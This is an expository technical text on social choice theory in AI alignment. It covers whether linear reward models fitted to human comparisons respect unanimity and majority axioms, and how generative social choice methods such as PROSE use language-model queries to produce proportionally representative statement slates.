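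A language model first turns the prompt and response into a feature vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If x_y is the feature vector of response y and θ is the vector of weights, the score is

$$r_\theta(y) = \langle \theta, x_y \rangle = \sum_j \theta_j\, x_{y,j}.$$

The same formula describes a person, with weights θ_i, as in Dai and Fleisig's feature model. Each response is a point and each person is a direction, and person i prefers y to z when ⟨θ_i, x_y − x_z⟩ is positive. Comparisons of a few responses provide evidence about all the others because they help determine weights that apply to every text. Training usually adjusts the features as well, but most of the theory holds them fixed.

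### Linear social choice

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) named this model linear social choice in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Each of m responses has a known feature vector. Each voter ranks the responses using their own weights on those features, which are not inputs to the rule. The rule must return a ranking that a single weight vector could produce.

That last requirement excludes most rankings. With two features, each pair of responses splits the possible directions in half, so m responses allow at most m(m − 1) rankings. Four responses allow 12 of the 24 possible rankings, and ten allow 90 of 3,628,800. A familiar voting rule may choose a ranking that is not among them.

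Ge and colleagues test rules against two axioms:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter ranks a above b, so does the output.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some weight vector produces that ranking, the rule returns it.

The first is Arrow's unanimity condition, which every standard voting rule satisfies in an ordinary election. The second extends the idea of a Condorcet winner to a whole ranking.

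They prove that fitting the weights by minimizing a convex loss on the comparisons can violate both axioms. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and the usual alternatives, and it holds even though every voter is linear and submits a complete ranking. Pareto optimality fails because the scores are restricted to linear ones. A Bradley–Terry fit that could set each score separately would follow the Borda count, which never overrules a unanimous preference.

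### A penalty for something nobody dislikes

Suppose the two features are technical detail and warmth, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Seventy percent of people care only about detail, and 30 percent care only about warmth. Nobody dislikes either. They compare every pair of these four responses equally often:

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1.27 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 0.59 |
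| C | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 1.2 | 5.2 | 0.57 |

Everyone prefers D to B because D has more of both features, but the best-fitting linear reward puts B above D. Its weights are about 0.012 for detail and −0.115 for warmth, so it penalizes warmth, which some people like and nobody dislikes. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the 70 percent rank the responses A, D, B, C, and a linear reward that weights only detail would produce that ranking.

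The negative weight on warmth arises from the comparisons among A, B and C, even without D. The majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 70 to 30, and the best-fitting scores put B halfway between A and C. Warmth falls in equal steps from C to B to A, so a negative weight on warmth reproduces this spacing exactly. Detail rises from 1 in B to 10 in A, so a positive weight on detail would leave B almost level with C.

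The comparison of D with B contradicts the negative weight but has little influence on the fit. The two responses differ by only 0.2 on each feature, so any moderate weights give them nearly equal scores. Raising D to a tie with B would reduce the loss on this comparison from about 0.70 to 0.69, but it would increase the loss on the other five pairs by more.

The mistake is tiny among the four compared responses, but it can grow large on responses that lie further apart. The model might write a fifth response, E, with a detail of 2 and a warmth of 10. Everyone would prefer E to B, but E's reward is only 0.02, compared with 0.59 for B. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the next stage of training would multiply the odds of B over E by about 280.

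Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. If voters agreed on everything, training could keep scaling up the weights until even the smallest unanimous difference counted. Disagreement prevents this, because a large score difference incurs a heavy loss from every voter who prefers the other response. The fit therefore prioritizes comparisons that are frequent or involve very different responses.

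### Rules that respect unanimity

One possible repair, recommended by Xiao and colleagues, is to fit the reward to the majority's choice for each pair. Ge and colleagues show that with linear scores this achieves pairwise majority consistency but still fails Pareto optimality. No rule that uses only the direction of each majority can be Pareto optimal in the linear model. When no weight vector reproduces all the majorities, the rule has to reverse at least one, and because it treats a 51 percent majority the same as a unanimous one, it may reverse a unanimous one. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem because they allowed each response to have any score.

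Ge and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top, using Copeland's count of majority wins. Each place goes to the response with the most wins among those that some weight vector could put there, given the places already filled and every unanimous preference. In the example, this gives the ranking A, D, B, C.

The rule satisfies both axioms and two others: a response that most voters rank first comes first, and a winner still wins if a voter moves it up their ranking. Computing the result requires solving on the order of m² small linear programs. Other voting rules adapt less well to linear rankings. Kemeny's rule, for example, picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters. It always respects unanimity in an ordinary election but can violate it when restricted to linear rankings.

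These guarantees cover only the m listed responses. Many weight vectors produce the same ranking of the list but can rank unlisted responses differently. For example, weights of 1 for detail and 0 for warmth rank the four responses A, D, B, C, and so do weights of 1 and −0.9. The second pair gives B a score of −3.5 and the unlisted E a score of −7. A developer could therefore follow the rule exactly and still deploy a reward that scores B above E, even though every voter prefers E.

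### Unanimity over every possible text

Dai and Fleisig had already argued that axioms for reward models should cover responses, and voters, that were absent from the training data. Writing a and a′ for feature vectors, they call a scoring function f ε-unanimous if, for any two responses,

$$\langle \theta_i, a - a' \rangle > \varepsilon \ \text{ for every voter } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(a) - f(a') > \varepsilon.$$

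The margin ε lets developers ignore very small differences. If ε = 0, the reward is linear, and there is some change all voters would welcome, the condition means that the reward's weights must be a combination of the voters' weight vectors with no negative coefficients. In the example, any mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) passes this test, while (0.012, −0.115) and (1, −0.9) fail it.

Hollender and Kraiczy study the same condition with principles instead of people as voters. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, written principles guide the comparisons, and one can treat each principle as a voter with its own direction. Unanimity is more relevant in this setting because thousands of annotators will rarely all agree about a pair, but one answer can easily be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another. A reward that scores the second answer higher is then plainly wrong.

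More flexible rewards do not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with two features and three voters. Their construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, within suitable limits on the parameters, and conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and transformers. A more flexible model needs a larger counterexample, but open-ended text provides enough possible responses to build one. The proofs do not show how often real data produces these failures.

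Changing the data works better. If comparisons cover all directions of the feature space equally, and the two responses in each comparison are always the same distance apart, then minimizing the loss gives a linear reward that respects unanimity on every pair, including pairs nobody compared. The proof requires at least two voters with different directions. Hollender and Kraiczy also give a counterexample in which the distances vary, so equal coverage alone is not enough.

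For the Bradley–Terry loss one can work out the result exactly. The loss on a comparison with score difference t is

$$-\log \sigma(t) = \log\!\big(2\cosh(t/2)\big) - t/2.$$

The first term is the same for t and −t, so it does not depend on which response a voter chose. On uniform data its total depends only on the length of θ. The second term alone therefore determines the direction of θ, which is the average of the voters' directions after scaling each to the same length.

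In the example this average is (0.7, 0.3), and the reward ranks the responses A, C, D, B. D is now above B, as everyone wants, but so is C, although 70 percent prefer B to C. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that pairwise majority consistency fails in this setting too, but they doubt that it is desirable here. With two groups, it would require the reward to adopt one group's weights entirely when that group makes up 51 percent, and the other group's entirely when it makes up 49 percent.

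Uniform data is hard to obtain because every direction in the data is a difference between two responses that some generator produced. Developers can rescale the distances and give rare directions more weight, but they cannot reweight a direction that never occurs. The meaning of "uniform" also depends on the units. If warmth ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, a different set of comparisons would count as uniform. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether a feature space has any natural uniform measure, and do not claim to know.

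### A majority or an average

Dai and Fleisig also rewrite Condorcet consistency for unseen responses. With voters drawn from a population, their condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[\langle \theta_i, a - a' \rangle\big] > \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(a) - f(a') > \varepsilon.$$

The expectation captures average utility, although they describe it as capturing majority preference. If everyone in the example gains one unit of utility per point of the feature they care about, 70 percent gain 1 from having B instead of C, and 30 percent lose 5. The average change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the condition requires a higher score for C, even though C loses the majority vote.

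A majority version would change the premise to require that more than half of voters have a positive ⟨θ_i, a − a′⟩. It could then produce majority cycles, which averages never do. The two versions agree if the voters' weights are spread symmetrically around their mean, as in a normal distribution. They differ when a minority cares strongly, as with B and C, and people who want a Condorcet condition would then want the majority version.

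Dai and Fleisig think some axioms have no clear equivalent for reward models, including resolvability, which rules out ties, and the majority criterion, under which an alternative that most voters rank first must win. Both concern a single winner, which a reward model does not choose. Ge and colleagues keep a version of the majority criterion by asking which response comes first on the list. This version does not extend to the whole feature space if features can take any value, because a linear reward then has no highest score.

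### What the axioms cost on real rankings

Ge and colleagues' rule depends on the assumption that every voter's ranking is linear in the features. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption. They also point out an incorrect weight vector in the earlier proof, which is easy to correct. In their simplest example, three responses differ in a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse, so if everyone likes the middle response best, no linear reward can rank it first.

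Their remedy adds a separate correction, which they call slack, to each listed response:

$$r(c) = \langle \theta, x_c \rangle + \varepsilon_c.$$

A linear program then finds the corrections with the smallest total absolute value that put every unanimous pair and every majority pair in the right order by at least a margin η. If the majorities form cycles, the method drops some majority pairs but never a unanimous one. A solution always exists because one can set all the weights to zero and space the corrections η apart. That takes a total of η⌊m²/4⌋ for m responses, and some sets of responses need at least half that much.

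A new response has no correction, so its score depends on the weights alone, and minimizing slack does not always produce good weights. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with one voter and four responses whose single feature has the values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The program that minimizes slack chooses a negative weight. On its own, that weight gets four of the six pairs wrong, while a positive weight would get only two wrong. They therefore add a penalty for pairs that the weights alone misorder.

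They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial drew 500 of the 2,710 groups, or 2,000 statements. A text-embedding model represented each statement, together with its question, as 768 features. The table gives the share of pairs that the weights alone put in the wrong order.

| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs |
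|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Slack with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

Ordinary training therefore reversed about one unanimous preference in 45, so the failure that Ge and colleagues proved possible does occur with real rankings, though not often. It did much worse on divided pairs. But the comparison favors the new programs, because they directly target the errors that the table counts, whereas Bradley–Terry training tries to match the size of each majority. The errors were also counted on the same pairs used for fitting. With at most 3,000 pairs and 768 adjustable weights, a method could satisfy many of the pairs without learning anything that applies to new statements.

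### Choosing a model as choosing a point

If utilities are linear, the effects of a deployed model on everyone can be summed up in one short vector. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two responses. For choice z, let α_z be the first response's feature vector minus the second's. A model with weights θ picks the first with probability σ(⟨α_z, θ⟩). Its impact is

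$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\langle \alpha_z, \theta\rangle) - \tfrac12\big)\Big],$$

which is the average change in each feature compared with tossing a coin every time. Person n's average gain over the coin is then ⟨θ_n, ψ(θ)⟩.

This gain is a complicated function of the model's weights but a linear function of its impact. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts form a convex set, and that every impact inside it comes from exactly one weight vector (ignoring directions in which the choices never differ). The corners correspond to models that always choose the same way, which finite weights can approach but not reach. Choosing a model therefore amounts to choosing a point in this set, so standard optimization methods apply.

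For example, suppose a model has to choose between A and B half the time and between B and C the other half. The possible impacts form a parallelogram with these corners:

| What the model chooses | Impact (detail, warmth) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | (2.5, −2.5) | 1.0 |
| A over B, C over B | (2, 0) | 1.4 |
| B over A, C over B | (−2.5, 2.5) | −1.0 |
| B over A, B over C | (−2, 0) | −1.4 |

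The first number in each impact is the gain of the 70 percent who care about detail, and the second is the gain of the 30 percent who care about warmth. The second row has the highest average. Compared with the first row, the larger group gains 0.5 less and the smaller group gains 2.5 more. A planner can also cut off part of the parallelogram by adding requirements, such as that no group may do worse than under the coin toss.

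People can manipulate a method that picks the highest average. If the larger group claimed to care three times as much as it does, the averaged weights would be (2.1, 0.3), and the model would switch to the first row. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore look for strategyproof methods, under which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. One is to hold a majority vote on each choice, which leads to the first row and an average gain of 1.0. Another is to adopt the preferences of one randomly chosen person, which gives an expected average gain of 0.4. A single model can reproduce the expected impact of that lottery, at least as a limit. Both methods discard information about how much people care, which lowers the average in this example.

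The set of possible impacts depends on which pairs of responses the model chooses between. Wojtowicz and colleagues take these pairs as given and assume finitely many prompts and responses. A model that writes freely must first generate the options, and the theorem does not cover how it should do so.

### What the features leave out

The formula for a person's gain also fails if utility is not linear. Suppose people value warmth up to 5 points and are indifferent to any more. Raising warmth from 0 to 5 and raising it from 5 to 10 have the same impact vector, but only the first benefits anyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues reply that their results apply unchanged if one adds features, in this case a feature for warmth above 5.

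The reply is correct, but adding features makes the model less informative about new responses. In the extreme case, where each response has its own feature, every preference is linear and every ranking is possible. Comparing two responses then gives no information about a third, just as votes for two candidates give no information about someone who did not stand. The corrections of Nasipuri and colleagues are features of this kind. Adding features also weakens welfare guarantees. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) bounds the distortion of voting rules in terms of the number of features d, whatever the number of responses. Under the paper's assumptions, the best bound for a randomized rule is proportional to √d.

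The main objection to all these guarantees is that they hold only as far as the features capture what people care about. Suppose the earlier answers recommending 10 and 100 milligrams of a drug are equally detailed and equally warm, but the larger dose is dangerous. If detail and warmth are the only features, both answers get the same score under any weights. Every patient would prefer the safe answer, yet the reward satisfies Pareto optimality because the model represents patients as caring only about detail and warmth, and therefore as indifferent between the two answers. An embedding with 768 features distinguishes far more than these two, but none of the theorems can establish that it distinguishes safe doses from dangerous ones. To find out, developers have to show people pairs of new answers that differ in the dose and check whether the reward agrees with their choices.

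## Choosing a representative set from all possible statements

A reward model reduces any disagreement about abortion to a single score, but a group can avoid this by choosing several statements, so that each member can find one that fits their view. Polis reports do this on a small scale by highlighting a few of the participants' statements to summarize the main viewpoints. Choosing such a set, or slate, from a finite list amounts to electing a committee, and voting theorists have several definitions of a proportional committee. Fish and colleagues extend the problem to every statement that anyone could write, and call their approach generative social choice.

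In the mathematical part of the approach, the researchers assume that a language model answers certain queries perfectly, and prove that a procedure built on those queries represents people fairly. In the empirical part, they measure how well a real model answers the same queries. The proofs don't depend on which model is used, so when a better one appears, researchers only have to repeat the measurements.

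### Two queries and a definition of fairness

Suppose n people want a slate of k statements. Person i has a utility u_i(α) for each statement α, which measures how fully α captures their view. The procedure can learn about statements and utilities only by making queries, of two kinds:

- A discriminative query, DISC(i, α), returns u_i(α).
- A generative query, GEN(S, r), takes a group S and a number r. It returns the statement, out of the whole universe of statements, that maximizes the r-th highest utility in the group.

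If r is 1, the query is meant to find a statement that makes the most satisfied member of the group as satisfied as possible. If r is the size of the group, it does the same for the least satisfied member.

The fairness condition is balanced justified representation (BJR). A slate W satisfies it if there is a way to assign each person i to a statement ω(i) in W, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), such that no group S of at least n/k people, statement α in the universe and level θ have

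$$u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \qquad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

A group of n/k people is large enough to claim one of the k places. If one statement could bring everyone in the group up to some level, at least one of them must already be at that level.

The equal-sized assignment makes the slate proportional. Suppose two people approve statements a and a′, a third approves b and b′, and the slate has three places. The slate {a, b, b′} gives everyone something they approve, so it satisfies the older condition of justified representation, but two thirds of the people get one third of the places. This slate fails BJR because one of the first two people has to be assigned to b or b′.

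Some stronger conditions for committees add up each person's utility over the whole slate, which Fish and colleagues argue would favor vague statements. Suppose a slate of two statements must represent two people. Each person has a detailed statement worth 3 to them and 0 to the other, and there are also two bland statements, each worth 2 to both people. The additive conditions require the bland pair because it gives each person a total of 4, while the detailed pair gives each person 3. BJR requires the detailed pair because it gives each person one statement that captures their view well.

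### Six people and two statements

The procedure that achieves BJR builds the slate one statement at a time. In each round, it makes a generative query about the people still in the pool, with r = n/k, and adds the resulting statement. It then uses discriminative queries to find the n/k remaining people who like that statement most, assigns them to it and removes them from the pool.

Suppose six residents want two statements about the future of a disused railway yard, so n/k is 3. The table gives their utilities, on a scale from 0 to 6, for three possible statements.

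| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Third highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park: make the whole yard a park | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Homes: build as many homes as will fit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Both: half park, half homes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

In the first round, GEN returns Park, whose third-highest utility, 4, is the highest of any statement. (With r = 6 it would have returned Both, the only statement that nobody rates 0.) Residents 1, 2 and 3 like Park most, so the procedure assigns them to it and removes them. In the second round, only residents 4, 5 and 6 remain, so each statement's third-highest utility is now its lowest, which is 0 for Park, 2 for Homes and 1 for Both. The procedure adds Homes, which completes the slate.

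Now suppose the universe contains every statement that anyone could write about the yard, and perfect queries still return Park and Homes. The first answer then means that no statement gives three residents more than 4 each. Any group of three that includes resident 1, 2 or 3 can therefore reach a common level of at most 4, and that resident already has at least 4. The only other group of three is residents 4, 5 and 6. The second answer means that no statement gives all of them more than 2, and Homes already gives each of them at least 2. So no group can complain, whatever statement it proposes.

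The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose a statement α gives every member of a group of at least n/k people a utility of at least θ. The whole group is still in the pool at the start of the first round in which the procedure removes one of its members, so α would give at least n/k people in the pool at least θ. The query returns a statement that does at least as well, and the procedure removes the people who like that statement most. The removed member therefore has a utility of at least θ, which is all BJR requires. The proof does not require α to have been generated by the procedure or proposed by anyone.

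For 100 people and five statements, the procedure needs only five generative queries and 300 discriminative ones.

BJR still allows some dissatisfaction. Residents 3, 4 and 5 would each gain a point if Both replaced the statement they have. They have no complaint under BJR because the highest level that Both gives all three is 3, and resident 3 already has 4. Fish and colleagues considered a stronger condition that would forbid any such group, but some populations have no slate that satisfies it. In their example, six people form two separate trios and the slate has three places, so one trio gets at most one statement. That trio's preferences form a cycle, so two of its members would always prefer a different statement.

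The condition also compares levels between people, treating one person's 4 as equal to another's. Stretching the scale in the same way for everyone does not affect the result. But a resident who never gives more than 3 tends to stay in the pool while the procedure removes more generous raters, and then has to share a statement with whoever is left.

### How many people fit in a prompt

To answer a generative query, a language model needs information about everyone in the group. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, each participant wrote between 124 and 1,324 words, and the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could process 128,000 tokens at a time. Text from a few hundred people would reach that limit, so it matters whether the procedure can work with queries about smaller groups.

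In the worst case, a procedure that can only query small groups cannot guarantee a representative set. Suppose there are 100 people and five places, and a query may cover at most 16 people. Everyone approves one popular statement, but for every group of up to 16 people there is also a narrow statement that only this group approves. Every query can then return the narrow statement for the group it covers. Five narrow statements satisfy at most 80 people. The other 20 are enough to claim a place, and they all approve the popular statement, but the procedure never finds it.

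If a query may cover 20 people, the procedure can imitate a query about all 100 by asking about every possible group of 20 and keeping the best answer. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ such groups. Fish and colleagues prove that an enormous number of queries is unavoidable in general. When each query covers an eighth of the population, no procedure can guarantee BJR with fewer than

$$\frac{2}{k}\,e^{\,n/(12k)}$$

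generative queries, however many discriminative queries it makes. For 10,000 people and ten statements this is about 3 × 10³⁵, although each query covers 1,250 people. A procedure with a realistic number of queries therefore needs prompts that grow in proportion to the population.

These results rely on a universe in which every possible group has a statement that all its members like and nobody else does. Real opinions have more structure, which can be measured by the VC dimension, a concept from learning theory. The VC dimension is the size d of the largest set of people that statements can divide in every possible way. This means that for each subset of the d people, there is a statement that everyone in the subset, and no one else among the d, rates at or above some level. In the earlier example of a vote on a tax rate, where people like a rate less the further it is from their ideal,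 the VC dimension is 2. With two voters, some rate can please both, neither, or only one of them, whichever one that is. With three voters, no rate can please the outer two and displease the one in the middle.

If the VC dimension is finite, the procedure can work with random samples. In each round it draws some people at random, makes the generative query about those who are still in the pool, and removes slightly fewer than n/k people to allow for sampling error. A large enough sample shows approximately what share of the population each statement satisfies at each level, for all possible statements at once. For this to work with a failure probability of at most p, the sample size only has to be of order

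$$k^4\big(d + \log(k/p)\big).$$

The population size n does not appear in this formula, so in principle the method could serve a whole country.

In practice the bound is still large. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people prefer statements close to their own position, d is 4. With five statements and a failure probability of one in a million, the formula gives about 12,000 people, which must still be multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. If we know only that statements are at most 60 English words long, d could be as high as about 1,200, and the formula gives about 760,000 people. Smaller samples may well be enough for real opinions, but the theorem does not prove this.

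### How well a language model answers the queries

Fish and colleagues tested their queries on 100 US residents' opinions about abortion. Each participant answered four open questions and summed up their position in three sentences. They also rated how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained each rating.

For a discriminative query, GPT-4o reads all of one person's answers and predicts how they would rate a new statement. It assigns a probability to each rating from 0 to 6, and the query returns the probability-weighted average. To check the predictions, the researchers withheld one of each person's five ratings at a time, which gave 500 test cases. The mean error was 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, the predictions ordered them correctly 86.7 percent of the time. This fell to 83.3 percent when the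 ratings came from two people rating the same statement, which is the comparison the procedure uses to decide whom to remove.

The test may have been somewhat easy. GPT-4o had written the five example statements itself, and two were so similar that participants' ratings of them had a correlation of 0.88. A model given a person's rating of one can largely predict their rating of the other. However, the procedure requires similar predictions, because the statements it generates mostly take positions that the examples already cover.

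The generative query was harder to get right. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for the statement with the highest r-th utility, changing r had little effect on the answers. The model was good at writing a statement for a given subgroup but bad at finding a subgroup whose members could agree. The final version therefore uses a clustering algorithm to find the subgroups. GPT-4o rates how well each of 50 opinions drawn from the participants' answers fits each person, and the algorithm groups people with similar ratings. The model then writes a statement for each of several groups, aiming to satisfy the least satisfied member. Finally, the discriminative query scores these statements and any unused ones from earlier rounds, and the best one goes on the slate.

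Instructing a model to maximize something doesn't guarantee that it will. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) objects to this sort of high-level prompting and instead builds a single consensus statement one token at a time, which it argues is easier to verify.

Nobody can measure how far the generated statements fall short of the best possible ones, because finding the best would require searching every possible statement. Fish and colleagues therefore compared them with statements that people wrote. They drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and had GPT-4o write a statement for each group. In 61 percent of cases, the least satisfied member was better off with the model's statement than with any of the four that members had written. If the model's statements had been no better than the participants', this would have happened 20 percent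 of the time. Choosing the best of four attempts by the model raised the figure to 79 percent.

However, all the ratings in this comparison came from the discriminative query, since participants never saw the generated statements. The 79 percent figure is also likely too high, because the same query was used to choose the best attempt and then to grade it. Statements that it happened to overrate were more likely to be chosen.

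### Five statements on abortion

The researchers then ran the whole procedure on the same 100 people, recruited in August 2024 to match the US population in gender and 2020 vote. Three of the five statements in the resulting slate say abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision. One says it should be illegal in most cases. The fifth opposes abortion as birth control but accepts it when the mother's life is in danger or, early in pregnancy, after rape or incest.

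The slate's three statements in favor of legal abortion are very similar, and the repetition reflects how many participants held that position. Each statement represents a fifth of the 100 participants, and about 60 participants had given their highest rating to one of the two example statements in favor of legal abortion.

A new sample of 100 US residents rated the five statements. They also rated five others that GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing everything the first 100 participants had said. For each slate of five, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

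| Rating of the assigned statement | Procedure's slate | Single-prompt slate |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 | 50 |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 | 28 |
| Below "well" (3) | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | 5.31 | 5.15 |

Of the 100 raters, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. This is good evidence that five generated statements can cover a divisive subject, since the raters were real people who had played no part in producing the slate. It is weaker evidence for the procedure itself, because the single prompt reached 78, and with 100 raters a difference of six could be chance.

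The researchers also checked each slate for violations of BJR by searching the other slate for statements that could give a group grounds to complain. A violation would need 20 people. The largest group they found had five people for the procedure's slate and nine for the single-prompt slate. This suggests that the procedure's slate is more proportional, but the search covered only five rival statements per slate, while BJR concerns every possible statement.

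### Word budgets and imperfect answers

The guarantee assumes perfect queries, and GPT-4o's answers were imperfect. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) work out how much of the guarantee still holds when the answers to both queries contain errors. They also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit of B words for the whole slate, so each statement counts toward the limit by its length. If 80 people share 160 words, each person controls two words, and a 12-word statement needs six supporters.

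Their revised generative query takes a group, a utility level and a maximum length, and returns the statement that the most people in the group rate at or above that level. The procedure starts at the highest level and tries different lengths. When a statement has at least as many supporters as its length requires, the procedure adds it to the slate, removes that required number of supporters, and continues. When no statement qualifies, it moves down a level.

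Four numbers describe the errors:

| Error | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β | A predicted utility may be wrong by up to β in either direction |
| γ | The generated statement has at least a share γ of the supporters that the best one would have |
| δ | Its supporters may value it up to δ less than the level requested |
| μ | It has to compete only with statements of up to μ times the permitted length |

They included μ because GPT-4o tended to write less than the word limit allowed.

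With these errors, a weaker form of BJR still holds. To have a complaint, a group must be at least 1/(γμ) times the size that the disputed statement would normally require. Every member's assigned statement must also fall more than 2β + δ below a level that the disputed statement would give them all.

For example, suppose β = 1, δ = 1, γ = 0.8 and μ = 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 6, with 100 people and a disputed statement that uses a fifth of the word budget. With perfect queries, 20 people who fell short of a common level could complain, but with these errors a complaint requires 28 people who all fall more than 3 points short. Three points is the distance between "moderately" and "excellently", so the guarantee now rules out only severe neglect of a sizeable group.

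Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other procedure could do much better with the same queries. None can guarantee a utility loss below 2β + δ. The factor of 2 arises because a prediction that may be off by β in either direction can give the same score to two statements whose true utilities differ by 2β. They also prove a lower bound on the required group size, which approaches 1/γμ as the slate gets longer.

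The analysis only partly answers the main objection to generative social choice. It shows that small errors cause small failures, which was not obvious because the original proof does not cover queries that are even slightly wrong. But β has to cover the worst prediction for any person and any statement, whereas the experiments measured an average. A mean error of 0.93 is compatible with some errors of 3 points, and if β is 3, then 2β is 6, which is the entire scale, and the guarantee is meaningless. The share γ is even harder to measure, because that would require knowing the best possible statement. Users can run the procedure without knowing the size of these errors, but they cannot tell how strong a guarantee they have.

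Simulations suggest typical results are much better than the worst case. Boehmer and colleagues created 60 artificial people with random positions on five issues and a universe of statements small enough to search completely. With perfect queries, the slates met the exact condition in all 100 trials. With β and δ at 1 and the other two numbers at 0.85, the most thorough version of the procedure violated the condition in 45 trials, but the average utility of people's assigned statements fell only from 4.49 to 4.26.

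### Drug reviews and a city in Kentucky

Boehmer and colleagues also built PROSE, a system that uses GPT-4o for both queries and needs only some text from each person. They tried it on three sets of 80 online drug reviews, two about a birth control pill and one about a weight-loss drug. A fourth set contained suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, from 41 participants in a Polis consultation. The researchers selected these participants so that their suggestions would overlap.

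The table gives the average utility of people's assigned statements on a scale from 1 to 6. The number in brackets is the share of 100 alternative statements that would have given some group a valid complaint.

| Method | Birth control, all ratings equally common | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
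| PROSE with five statements of any length | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| One statement per cluster of similar people | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| Single prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
| Single prompt with only the topic | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE has the highest average and the fewest violations in every column. Of the 16 differences in average utility, 14 are statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and the other two are both for the weight-loss drug. The second row is the closest to the original method of Fish and colleagues. Its slates did worse even though they were two to three times as long as the others, apparently because five statements could not cover all the opinions.

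GPT-4o scored all of these slates, using a different and more elaborate prompt than the one inside PROSE, and no person rated them. The alternative statements for the violation test came from PROSE's own run, so PROSE had already had the chance to put them on its slate, while the other methods had not. For both reasons, the comparison is weaker evidence than the abortion pilot, in which people judged the statements.

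To check the scores against real opinions, Boehmer and colleagues used votes from the full Bowling Green consultation. They selected the 51 users who had cast at least five votes for and five against other people's statements. GPT-4o then predicted each user's opinion of ten of those statements from the user's own comments. For 84 percent of users, the average prediction was higher for the statements they had voted for than for those they had voted against. This figure was the same for the prompt inside PROSE and the one used for scoring.

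This test is lenient because a model can pass it for a user while getting several of the ten statements wrong. The two prompts also shared some mistakes. Each failed for eight users, and four of those users were the same. Unrelated errors would have overlapped for only one or two. When both prompts misjudge a person in the same way, PROSE's mistakes will be scored as successes.

PROSE's slates are also fragmented, which can make them tiresome to read even when they satisfy the proportionality condition. One of the birth control slates has 14 statements, including two that differ only in whether side effects "settle down" or "subside", and one that just says "Disappointing." Boehmer and colleagues explain that a long statement that many people like fairly well narrowly fails to qualify at a high level, while a short one that a few of them like very much does qualify, and the procedure removes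 those people. At the next level down, the long statement lacks enough supporters because some have already been removed, so another short statement is chosen instead.

### Simulated people in 2026

Each PROSE run took between 31 and 65 minutes and processed at least 9.6 million input tokens. This is acceptable for a public consultation but far too slow for a chatbot. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) study a chatbot that, when asked about a contentious subject such as compulsory military service, consults simulations of individual people and combines their answers into one reply. They reject the generative query as too slow for this use because it takes many calls to a language model.

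The chatbot has time to consult perhaps ten simulations out of a thousand, so it needs a rule for choosing them. In the simplest version of the method, each of the n simulated people writes a response and receives one unit of money. A place among the k selected responses costs n/k units. The rule gradually lowers the rating a response must reach, and selects a response once the people who rate it that highly can jointly pay for it. Kraiczy and colleagues prove that the result is proportional in a sense related to BJR. If a group is large enough to claim m places and all its members rate some unselected response at or above a certain level, then at least m selected responses must each be rated at or above that level by some member of the group.

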